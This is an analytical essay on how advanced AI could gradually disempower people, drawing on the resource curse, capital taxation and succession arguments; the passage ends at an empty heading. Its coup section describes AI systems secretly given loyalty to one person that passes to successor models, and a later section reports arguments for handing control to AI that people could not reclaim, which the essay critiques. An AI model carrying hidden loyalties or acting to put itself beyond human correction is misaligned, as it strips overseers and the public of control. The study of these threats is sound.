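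Some oil states treat their people better than others. Drago and Laine quote Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's rate only fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people for long under AI, because a ruler with better surveillance and autonomous weapons could spot and defeat most threats.

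The comparison with oil has weaknesses. In a standard definition of the rentier state, the income comes from foreigners, goes directly to the government, and takes only a few people to produce. AI might meet the third condition, but its customers are often at home and its profits mostly go to private companies. AI companies also have to keep spending to stay ahead of rivals, whereas an oilfield keeps its value with little effort from its owner. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that, in its scenario, AI progress seems to stop at the point where AI can do every job but is not yet dangerous, with a few owners all staying at about the same level.

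### Evidence from oil states

Researchers have spent more than two decades testing whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm products and other commodities did not.

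Ross found at least limited support for three explanations of how oil hinders democracy. Oil income lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for security forces, and it produces growth without the social changes, such as better education, that usually encourage democracy. Only the first explanation assumes that people who pay taxes demand a say in return, and not all specialists accept that. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence of it in the Middle East, where heavy taxes had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

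A decade later, Haber and Menaldo (2011) came to the opposite conclusion, finding no tendency for oil and other resources to block democracy. They used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries, such as culture, would not distort the result.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it democratised at more than twice the rate of countries with it, or five times the rate if only larger producers count as oil countries. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments taking over the oil industry in the 1970s, because until then foreign companies had kept most of the income from oil in developing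 countries.

Suppose a valuable resource affects democracy mainly through the income it gives governments. Private companies now receive most of the income from AI, so the closest match would be the period before the 1970s, when oil had no clear effect on democracy. A government that nationalised its AI companies or came to depend on taxing them would be closer to the later period, when governments received more of the oil income. Until then, the companies would hold the money and the influence it buys.

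Later research has not settled the debate over the resource curse. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, suggest that scholars may be further from agreement than they were ten years earlier. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find that the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, while Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found apparent evidence of a curse only when they ignored whether a country already had institutions that support democracy. In a recent case, Guyana discovered a huge amount of oil, but Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that this has not changed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

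Researchers agree more on the narrower claim that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power. Ross (2015) calls the evidence for it robust, and Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, call it substantial, though they see no consensus on the wider curse. The case that oil turns democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. By analogy, AI income would be most dangerous for people who already live under authoritarian governments.

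Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it discovered oil in the 1960s, it had been a democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine conclude that strong institutions can break the curse if they are in place before the wealth arrives. The same reader replied that Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, their contrasting case, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that institutions alone explain the outcome.

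Norway is also a mild test of what happens when a state needs its people less. Oil provides about 30% of the government's revenue. Most of the rest still comes from people who work and spend, and they also staff the army and government offices. No oil state has been able to do without its people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once, so evidence from oil states could lead readers to underestimate the risk from AI.

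### The capacity to disrupt

Trammell and Patel accept that work may have helped people win political power, but they do not think people must keep working to hold on to it. They distinguish between power that comes from being needed for production and power that comes from being able to cause destruction. AI may take away the first kind, but it could also let more people do serious damage, which could make them too dangerous to ignore even if nobody needs their work.

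Trammell and Patel hope a society could give everyone enough power to demand a say without giving anyone enough to ruin it, and they do not recommend blackmail. They compare democracy to exercise, which most people once got from work. When physical jobs disappeared, people had to start going to the gym, and democracy might similarly need deliberate effort once work no longer supports it.

The power to disrupt society through destructive attacks would be a poor substitute for the power to strike. A strike gets stronger as more people join, and it ends when they return to work. Because a destructive attack may need only one person and can't be undone, it gives influence to the most ruthless people rather than the majority. It also gives governments a strong reason to watch everyone, which many frightened citizens would support.

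Their argument that democracies can keep voting rights is stronger. Retired people vote and receive large public pensions in many countries, although their governments no longer need their work. This is encouraging but not a full test, because retired people live among workers who expect to retire one day. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that voting rights are permanent, arguing that they are difficult to take away once political parties have formed. Parties, constitutions and habits could survive automation, but it would replace the officials who might refuse to falsify an election and the soldiers who might refuse to close a parliament. That protection would be lost unless governments built AI systems that also refused.

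### Coups that need fewer people

A coup that needs many helpers is likely to be exposed. Suppose it needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduced the number of people needed to 10, that chance would rise to about 90%. Real people influence each other, so their choices are not independent, but a small conspiracy is still much less likely to be exposed than a large one.

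*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group take power. First, a head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person instead of to the law. Second, someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into AI systems that others then use. Because copies of a system share its loyalties, one hidden change could affect a whole army, and AI that helps design its successors might pass the loyalty on. Third, a few people at a company or in a government could have much better AI than everyone else and use it to plan and to gain military or political advantages.

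The danger could therefore come from an elected leader, a general or the head of an AI company, even if AI has no goals of its own. Better alignment could increase the danger, because an AI system that reliably obeyed its owner would also obey orders to break the law.

There are reasons to expect a coup that relies on AI to fail. The group behind it would have to trust AI systems whose reasoning it might not understand, and a mistake could be fatal. Other agencies and companies would also have AI, which they could use to look for hidden loyalties. Better AI would help the group only while it kept its lead. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on reasoning about how coups work.

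### Computing capacity and power between countries

A large population has usually made a country stronger, because it supplies workers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, a country's strength would depend more on its chips and the electricity to run them. China has about four times as many people as the United States, but it may have a serious disadvantage in computing capacity.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The main problem is chips rather than electricity, which China has plenty of. Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American competitor Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

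Two sites cannot show how much computing capacity each country has in total. Countries can also rent capacity abroad or use better software to get more out of each chip. A government also does not automatically control the chips on its territory. Colossus 2 belongs to a company, and a government that wanted to use it for national purposes would have to pay, persuade or compel that company.

A country's economic lead could still grow quickly if machines build more machines. If one country produced 20% of the world's output and grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 10%, it would produce more than all other countries combined after a little over 8 years. Trammell and Patel warn that a country that attracted most of the world's capital could become strong enough to threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions on it.

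Competition between countries also puts pressure on governments to give AI more authority at home. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep people in charge of defence and economic planning to lose ground to countries that do not. A general who waits an hour for human approval may lose to one whose AI responds in a second. Governments could agree to keep people involved, but each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement.

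### Machine research and state policy: the case of encryption

In late 2026, research by AI began to change what governments told their own agencies to do. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before announcing the findings. They did not name the affected methods or publish how the attacks work, and said the public faced no immediate threat.

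Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Record (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was real and affected methods now in use. According to a New York Times story that Digg summarised in December, the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research.

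Governments had already planned to change standards, so AI affected only the timing of the policy. But it did so within days, and the knowledge behind the change belonged first to two companies. A government that had found the weaknesses itself could have used them to read other countries' messages. Instead, the NSA could only ask the companies to stop, although governments have stronger powers that it might have used later.

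People rather than AI made the political decisions in this case. Company staff chose whom to tell, and officials chose what to advise. Different people in the same positions might have published the attacks, sold them or kept them secret. The case shows that AI can change the choices a state faces, and that a small group with better AI than everyone else can hold information that matters to national security.

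### How losses could reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one area of society, the loss can spread to others through the connections between them. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. People might also use these connections to win back influence. Voters could tax AI companies, for instance, or public opinion could restrain a government.

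Attempts to help people can move the problem elsewhere by giving the government more power over them. If the state supported people who had lost their wages, they would have enough to live on, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them and could threaten to cut off their income. If voters gave the government power to protect them from manipulative AI content, it would gain more control over what they read and believed.

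Culture matters because it shapes what people want from companies and governments. Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas and customs as competing to spread. In the past, an idea that badly harmed the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea, because they can write, recommend and repeat it without being harmed by it. They could also try out new ideas much faster than people learn to recognise the harmful ones. In an early and mostly harmless example, a moody chatbot personality called Sydney appeared in Microsoft's Bing in 2023. People wrote about it so much that it entered the training data of later models, and other companies' AI systems could easily be led to imitate it.

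Whether such losses keep growing depends on how large a further loss each one causes. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and lose 10. If each loss causes another 0.6 times as large, the further losses are 6, 3.6 and so on, and the total levels off at 25. If each loss causes another 1.1 times as large, the losses grow until people have no influence left. But if people notice each loss and win back half of it before it causes the next, the total in the second case levels off at about 11. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real society.

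In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance. The paper criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, in a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In the past, people have organised against new technologies, fought over them and changed how others used them. Jedlička therefore expects sharp turns and reversals.

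Some of these effects might come before the technology does, because people act on what they expect to happen. Customers who expect a bank to fail, for example, can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that extremely powerful AI is about to arrive. Workers who expected to lose everything in five years might protest before then.

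The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and work together to stop it. They think this effort might fail because companies and governments would use their growing power against it, but they do not work out how that conflict would unfold. But Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed, and presents the historical comparisons as a guide to what could happen, not a forecast.

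The timing of any upheaval could matter more than its size. If it came early, while governments still needed human soldiers and taxpayers, people could win lasting concessions by Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning. But early unrest would also give governments a reason to automate their police and armies sooner.

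## How this differs from human extinction and human irrelevance

"Human irrelevance" could describe people who have lost their bargaining power but still live well, or people who have kept their wealth but can't change anything important. The possible outcomes differ in whether people are alive, whether they have what they need, whether production serves their wants, and whether they can change course if they dislike where things are heading.

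| Outcome | Alive | Needs met | Production serves their wants | Can change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI works for purposes people set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comfortable dependence | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Poverty beside a rich AI economy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Recoverable disaster | Yes | No | Barely | Yes |
| Human extinction | No | – | – | – |

Suppose nobody in a city has a job. Voters want more parks and shorter hospital waits, so AI systems draw up the plans, build the parks and run the hospitals. Four years later, voters want cheaper homes more than parks, so the AI systems build housing on half of the parkland. As in the first row, people have done almost none of the work and made few of the daily decisions, but if voters had wanted different things, they would have got a different city.

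In another city, AI systems also build parks and run hospitals, and the residents are just as satisfied. But when voters ask for cheaper homes, nothing happens. For four years, nobody could have distinguished the two cities using data on incomes, health or even satisfaction. The difference appears only when people want something the AI systems were not already doing.

The answers can also differ from person to person. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AI does what its owners want, a few people in leading governments and AI companies would probably keep control while everyone else lost it. Its author guesses that outcomes in which researchers solve technical alignment but all humans still lose power are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

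Automation alone does not explain why humans would go extinct. No longer needing workers gives a company a reason to stop hiring people, but not to kill them. The threat to people's lives would have to come from something else, such as a war or competition for the land that grows their food. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even a disaster that killed billions could leave survivors, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees.

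### Being unneeded at work

People are economically irrelevant if nobody needs their work, politically irrelevant if they cannot influence what governments do, and morally irrelevant if nobody has a reason to care what happens to them. People can be irrelevant in any one of these ways without being irrelevant in the others.

Retired people do little paid work but can still vote governments out. Young children neither work nor vote, yet the law requires adults to look after them, and most people consider harming a child worse than harming an adult.

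Both comparisons are incomplete, because retired people used to work, and children have loving parents and will grow up to work and vote. People too disabled ever to work are a closer comparison. Rich democracies now support them and generally let them vote, which shows that societies can protect people whose work they do not need. But during the twentieth century, many of the same countries locked such people in institutions or sterilised them.

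In all these cases, the protectors are human. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson considers what might protect people from much more capable machines, and compares living among them to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to offer, so it matters little whether the locals share the retiree's values, as long as they respect property and keep the peace. Hanson thinks people could have a long and prosperous future if the machines used the same law among themselves as with people. Assadi's argument for AI property rights, also discussed in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), similarly relies on a shared system of property. Both arguments fail if a single AI has no rivals.

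The retiree also benefits from living among people who could retire there themselves. Machines would never be in that position.

People might also feel irrelevant when the answer to all four questions is yes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes "ikigai risks", from the Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which people are safe and comfortable but have nothing meaningful left to do because AI does everything better. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* reports that the philosopher Bostrom expects AI could become superhuman even at child care. The article looks to aristocrats, monks, athletes and retired people for examples of how people fill their days without needing to be useful. But they chose that life or earned it, and a 20-year-old who had never been needed might find it harder.

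### An economy without human buyers

A common reply to fears about automation is that if people lost their wages, companies would have no customers and would have to stop automating. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, a personal essay from July 2025, illustrates this with the union leader Walter Reuther's remark to Henry Ford that robots do not buy cars.

In national accounts, the buyers of output need not be households. For the world as a whole, output is the sum of household consumption, investment and government spending. If these were 60, 20 and 20 in one year and 5, 90 and 5 in another, total output would be 100 in both years. In the second year, a mining company might sell metal to a robot maker, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the mining company.

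But past investment booms ended when the investments stopped paying. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* attributes this to people's role in raising productivity. Cars, for example, made other industries more productive mainly by moving people around. If AI could invent things and put the inventions to use, investment could keep paying without people. Suppose every 100 machines can replace those that wear out and build 20 more each year. An owner starting with 100 machines who reinvests everything will have about 620 after ten years without selling anything to a household.

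This answers the practical objection but not Scott Alexander's earlier one, that nobody would finance a loop of companies that served no one. Somebody has to want the machines or what they can do. That could be an AI system whose goals require ever more computing power, a government that wants more weapons than its rivals, or an investment fund whose instructions to grow set no stopping point.

Korinek (2018) provides a model of such an economy in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*. Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek treats both as entities that supply work and use up output to maintain themselves, improve or multiply:

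Xʰ + Xᵐ = Y = F(Aʰ × Lʰ, Aᵐ × Lᵐ, T)

Xʰ and Xᵐ are the output that humans and machines use, and Y is total output. Production depends on human and machine work (Lʰ and Lᵐ), the productivity of each (Aʰ and Aᵐ), and a fixed resource such as land or energy (T). Keeping more machines leaves less for people when the machines are unproductive, but both can gain once machines are productive enough to add more than they use.

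Machines could gain a larger share of output legally, like the AI holding in the earlier example that reinvested all its returns, or they could take it through cunning or force. Korinek concludes that an economy run by machines, for machines, is possible even if the machines are not conscious.

Official statistics might not reveal such a change. If an AI system bought a data centre for its own purposes, statisticians would record the purchase as business investment. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* suggests watching for high unemployment combined with low inflation and fast growth, a falling share of household consumption, and profits that come increasingly from sales to other businesses. But an ordinary investment boom could produce the last two signs.

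People could be rich even if household consumption were a small share of output. If that share fell from 60% to 5% while output grew 1,000-fold, people would consume about 83 times as much as before.

### Bostrom's "Disneyland without children"

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society with more complex and intelligent structures than anything on Earth today, but no one who is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He compares it to a Disneyland without children.

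Competition could produce such a society without anyone intending it. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion guide to the book, artificial minds might lose consciousness or valuable experiences if these did not help them earn wages. Suppose two AI accountants do equally good work, but one spends 10% of its computing time enjoying music. The music lover needs about 11% more computing power for the same job, so customers choose the other, and the owner of the chosen AI makes more copies of it. After many rounds of this, none of the remaining AI accountants enjoy music.

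The example assumes that an AI can do complicated work without having experiences. If such work always involved experiences, competition could not remove them without making the AI worse at its job. Competition might still remove the pleasant experiences and keep the unpleasant ones.

Nobody knows which AI systems would have experiences, and people also disagree about whether experience is what matters morally. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* says that if only conscious beings matter, it is doubtful that any existing AI system matters. But if having desires is enough, even without consciousness, some existing systems may already matter. Bostrom's society would then not be empty, because its machines would at least be getting what they wanted.

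*The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* defends the importance of experience with a thought experiment. Imagine that God takes away everything it feels like to be you, but offers to let you keep every function of your mind, including the ability to use and act on information. The paper argues that this offer would be no comfort, because a good life is impossible without experience. People who share this intuition will regard Bostrom's society as worthless, however productive it is.

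If AI systems do have experiences, the conclusion could reverse. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds might get far more benefit from each unit of resources than people do, partly because so many of them could exist. An economy that devoted 99% of its output to machines could therefore contain much more happiness than today's, or much more suffering. GDP would be the same whether the machines were happy, miserable or had no experiences at all.

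### From relative to absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues would call the residents of the city that ignores its voters relatively disempowered, because they live well but have lost their influence. They could become absolutely disempowered, unable to secure basic needs, even while their incomes rose, because machines can make some things in almost unlimited quantities but not others.

The Joint Vienna Institute's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024) lists land, physical space, energy and raw materials among the things that would stay scarce. People need land and energy for food, water and warmth, and AI systems need them for data centres, factories and power stations.

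Suppose people start with all the spending in an economy. Output then grows 1,000-fold, the human share of spending falls to 1%, and the supply of land and energy grows only 5-fold. If buyers receive land and energy in proportion to what they spend overall, the change could go like this:

| Output | Human share of spending | Human income | Supply of land and energy | People's land and energy, compared with the start |
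|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 70% | 7 | 1.5 | 105% |
| 100 | 8% | 8 | 3 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 5 | 5% |

Human income never falls, and at first people also have slightly more land and energy. By the end, their income is ten times higher, but the price of land and energy has risen 200-fold compared with other goods, so they can buy only a twentieth as much land and energy as before. They might be unable to afford food even if they own excellent phones.

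Whether they would survive depends on how much they need. If they originally used four times as much land and energy as bare survival required, they would now have a fifth of the minimum. They would survive only if better technology, such as growing food indoors with little land, cut that minimum by at least 80%.

People would also try to spend more of their income on necessities. If they went from spending 10% of it on land and energy to spending all of it, while AI buyers kept spending 10%, people would get about 46% of the land and energy they used to have. In the example, this would be enough to survive, but they would have no money left for anything else.

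The most doubtful assumption behind this result is that AI buyers would want the same land and energy as people. They might prefer deserts or space, where solar power could be plentiful and nobody grows food. The energy supply could also grow far more than 5-fold, because the sunlight reaching Earth carries thousands of times more energy than people use. But if people accounted for only 1% of spending, supply would have to grow 100-fold for them to keep what they had, which is impossible for land on Earth.

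Who owns land and energy could greatly change the result. If land and energy earned 10% of all income and people owned all of both, the human share of income could not fall below 10%. A family with its own farm could ignore the market price and keep growing food. For the human share to fall to 1%, people would first have to sell or lose most of their land.

Households that own land might have little choice about selling it. Suppose a household pays 2% of its income in property tax. If the land's price rises 200-fold and the household's income rises tenfold, the same tax rate takes 40% of its income. A law that exempted homes and farms from the tax, or reserved some land for people, would prevent this.

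*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that governments could also tax what AI systems earn at more than 50% and give the money to people. A 50% tax would raise the human share in the last row from 1% to about 50%, leaving people with around 2.5 times as much land and energy as they started with. But governments would do this only if they still answered to people or chose to protect them anyway.

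The buyers who outbid everyone else might be people rather than machines. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes Korinek's concern that superintelligent machines or artificially enhanced humans could take a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary people below subsistence. The arithmetic would be the same if a few thousand very rich people did the other 99% of spending.

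### What makes a loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki call a loss of human influence permanent only if no realistic way of restoring it remains, so having little influence today does not prove that the loss is permanent. Voters in a city that ignores them, for example, might still be able to hire a different AI company, win in court or bring back retired staff who know how to run the hospitals.

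People could also have a great deal of influence today and be about to lose it forever. For example, voters might freely give an AI system authority that nobody could later take back. Conversely, if people lost their influence and had not regained it after 50 years, that would not show that they never could. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why each remaining way to regain influence would fail.

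Permanent losses can follow a disaster, but they can also arrive without one. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two:

P(permanent loss) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a disaster)

Here a permanent loss can be extinction, a collapse of civilisation that people can never reverse, or lasting disempowerment. Q is the chance of avoiding all three after a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate these numbers. If the chance of a disaster were 10%, Q were 80%, and the chance of a permanent loss without a disaster were 3%, the total chance of a permanent loss would be 5%. Emergency food stores and backup power might raise Q to 90%, which would cut the total to 4%. These measures would do little to reduce the 3%, because people who gradually handed over control might never face an emergency.

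*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons for optimism about slow change. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but people could study a gradual process as it unfolded and use powerful AI to help fix it. They would also all have a strong reason to stop it if everyone were losing power.

People's ability to respond may shrink while they are still learning about the problem. Once staff have retired, competing suppliers have closed and governments have automated their police, people may understand the problem but be unable to do much about it. Slow change helps only if people act on early warnings while they still can, and they may not recognize a warning if disempowerment begins with higher incomes and better services.

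### Is losing control always a catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe can happen without killing anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that the philosopher Toby Ord treats extinction as one of several threats to humanity's long-term future. Kulveit and colleagues argue that permanent human disempowerment would also be an existential catastrophe. People might live comfortably for thousands of years, but they could never again correct a serious mistake or attempt something the AI systems did not support.

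Calling this a catastrophe requires a value judgement as well as a prediction. Some people think control matters in itself, so that a life arranged entirely by others is worse even if it is pleasant. Others value control mainly as insurance. If an AI system that nobody can correct has a 1% chance each century of turning against people's interests, the chance that it still serves them after 10,000 years is about 37%. People would do much better if they could repair it whenever it went wrong. But people also make terrible decisions, and a similar calculation could be made about leaving them in charge.

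In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, because AI could become wiser, more knowledgeable and faster than any human government and might be less likely to commit moral errors on the scale of slavery. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over control only to AI systems that are demonstrably aligned, good at philosophy, consistent and far more intelligent than people. These systems would also have to remain willing to revise their values and have already made good decisions when less was at stake.

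Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that this would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that few people think it wrong to deny children the vote, and that voters already leave most decisions to elected representatives. Keeping humans in charge would also disenfranchise digital minds, which might vastly outnumber people. As a compromise, people could keep the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

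These comparisons leave out the ability to take back control. Children grow up and get the vote, and voters can dismiss their representatives. Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI systems to keep revising their own values, but that would not let people overrule them. The compromise would protect people only if the AI systems kept to it or people could enforce it. The argument about digital minds also assumes that they would have experiences or otherwise matter morally.

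*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly suggests that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, and compares human decision-making once such AI exists to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This is persuasive if people can verify that the AI is aligned, but if they are wrong, they may be unable to correct the mistake.

Others would accept a future that no longer belonged to humans. Bostrom's early definition of existential risk, which Sienicki and Sienicki cite, concerns the future of intelligent life that originated on Earth, not humans specifically. On that definition, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe if worthy AI systems carried on. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in his 1988 book, *Mind Children*.

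The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks such a succession is inevitable. He argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that no government or shared view controls the whole world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton includes augmented humans among the possible successors and says people can choose whether to regard AI as their offspring or as something alien. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

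The last of the four reasons is the least certain. The most intelligent people do not generally rule today's societies, because laws, numbers, money and force matter too. Even if succession were inevitable, people could still influence what kind of successors they had.

Patel, who interviewed Sutton, accepted all four reasons but did not find them as comforting as Sutton did. He argued that being related to one's successors is not enough, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand the future to them. Parents try to teach their children to be honest and to refuse to cause harm, without planning their whole lives, and Patel thought people should aim for something similar with AI.

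Hanson has defended a more tolerant attitude towards one kind of successor, emulated human minds. *Superintelligence 18* quotes his comparison of people who hastily reject such a future to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, records another argument, made by four speakers, that AI could carry life from Earth into space. With life in more than one place, a single catastrophe would be less likely to end all of it. But if the machines had no experiences, they might preserve human knowledge with no one to value it, as in Bostrom's society.

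Sutton told Patel that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or how countries are run, so they may have less to lose than they think. Individuals do have little influence, but together people can still vote out a government, refuse to fight or overthrow a ruler. Permanent disempowerment would take away all of these powers. Sutton also said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and a succession could be voluntary only if people were still able to refuse it.

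## Policies meant to keep income and decisions with people

Most proposals protect either people's share of income or their share of decisions, because securing one does not secure the other. A government could pay everyone a generous income and still leave every important decision to AI systems, or reserve those decisions for people while most of the money went to a few owners. Few proposals try to protect people's share of production, which would mean steering technology forever to keep human work scarce. Trammell and Patel consider that hopeless.

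### Sharing the income from capital

Growiec and colleagues survey the main proposals for protecting income and ask how each would work once capital earned nearly everything.

An invented economy shows the differences. It has 100 people and produces 1,000 a year. Capital earns 980, all of which goes to ten owners, and wages make up the other 20. The owners spend a tenth of their income and reinvest the rest. Output later grows to 10,000 while wages stay at 20. Land and other natural resources earn 5% of output, which is roughly their share of world income today. If the policies had no effect on saving or investment, they would pay each person these amounts every year:

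| Policy | When output is 1,000 | When output is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed basic income | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Equal shares in half of all capital | 4.9 | 49.9 |
| 50% tax on capital income, paid out equally | 4.9 | 49.9 |
| Tax that takes half of all consumer spending | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Tax that takes all income from land and resources | 0.5 | 5.0 |

If a universal basic income is a fixed amount, it soon becomes a small share of a growing economy. In the example, the payments fall from 49% of output to less than 5%. To prevent this, the government would have to link them to something that grows with the economy, such as capital income.

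Universal basic capital instead gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. In one version, large companies hand some of their shares to a public fund, which issues equal holdings to the whole population. The payments then grow with the capital. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell these holdings or acquire other people's, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. For example, after Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold them cheaply for cash.

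A 50% tax on capital income could fund the same payments, but the ten owners would still own everything. They would have reason to hide their income, move it abroad, or lobby for payments to grow more slowly than profits. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect basic capital to work better, though they call this prediction speculative. They favour either basic capital or a basic income funded by capital taxes and linked to capital income, because both draw on the income that keeps growing.

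Governments could also charge companies before they build computing capacity or robots. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, governments cap the production of both, auction permits to build them, and use the revenue to pay every citizen a dividend. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the cap limits growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs. Growiec and colleagues treat the permit scheme as a capital tax combined with a basic income. Permits are harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies pay before they build, but governments must closely monitor the places where building is allowed.

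Taxing land is attractive because nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it. But the tax can never raise more than the land earns, which is the limit given in the last row of the table. If a field earns its owner $100 a year and the tax is $110, nobody will want to own it.

### Can one country tax capital?

Trammell and Patel argue that a high, progressive, global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme under full automation. Full automation would also make such a tax easier to justify in some ways. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

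One proposal is to tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had saved for their own old age but did not live to spend. An inheritance tax should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on the living.

The main difficulty is that owners can invest elsewhere. Automation would make this easier, since a factory without workers does not need to be near skilled people. It might even operate in international waters or in space, outside every country's tax system.

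Faster growth would also help investors move capital out of reach of a tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor reinvests everything, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after a little over eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes about seven months.

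Governments could keep capital from moving to countries with lower taxes by agreeing on a common tax. But each would gain by breaking the agreement, and a country that attracted enough capital could become too powerful to punish. Trammell and Patel see only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help by detecting cheating quickly and making promises more credible.

### Who bears a capital tax?

Albrecht objects that a capital tax could hurt workers even if every country adopted it. Savers can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it. If they insist on a certain return after tax, they will fund fewer machines until machines are scarce enough to earn it. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall.

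The simple production formula from earlier shows how large the effect could be. Suppose workers receive 60 of an output of 100, and savers require a 5% return after tax. If the government takes half of all capital income, machines must earn 10% before tax, ignoring wear. Capital eventually shrinks by more than two-thirds, and wages fall from 60 to about 38. The tax raises roughly 13, so even if workers received all of it, they would have only about 50, less than the 60 they earned without the tax.

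Albrecht adds that this gets worse when firms can easily substitute between machines and people, because they then cut capital more sharply when it becomes expensive. Trammell and Patel's argument about inequality relies on the same easy substitution.

This objection is serious while wages still matter, but it is much weaker under full automation. If wages made up only 2 of every 100 units of income, workers could lose at most 2 units in wages. A 10% tax on capital income would raise about 6.5 units, even if it shrank the economy by a third. The right policy may therefore depend on how far automation has gone, and a heavy capital tax could do a lot of harm if governments introduced it too early.

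### Consumption taxes

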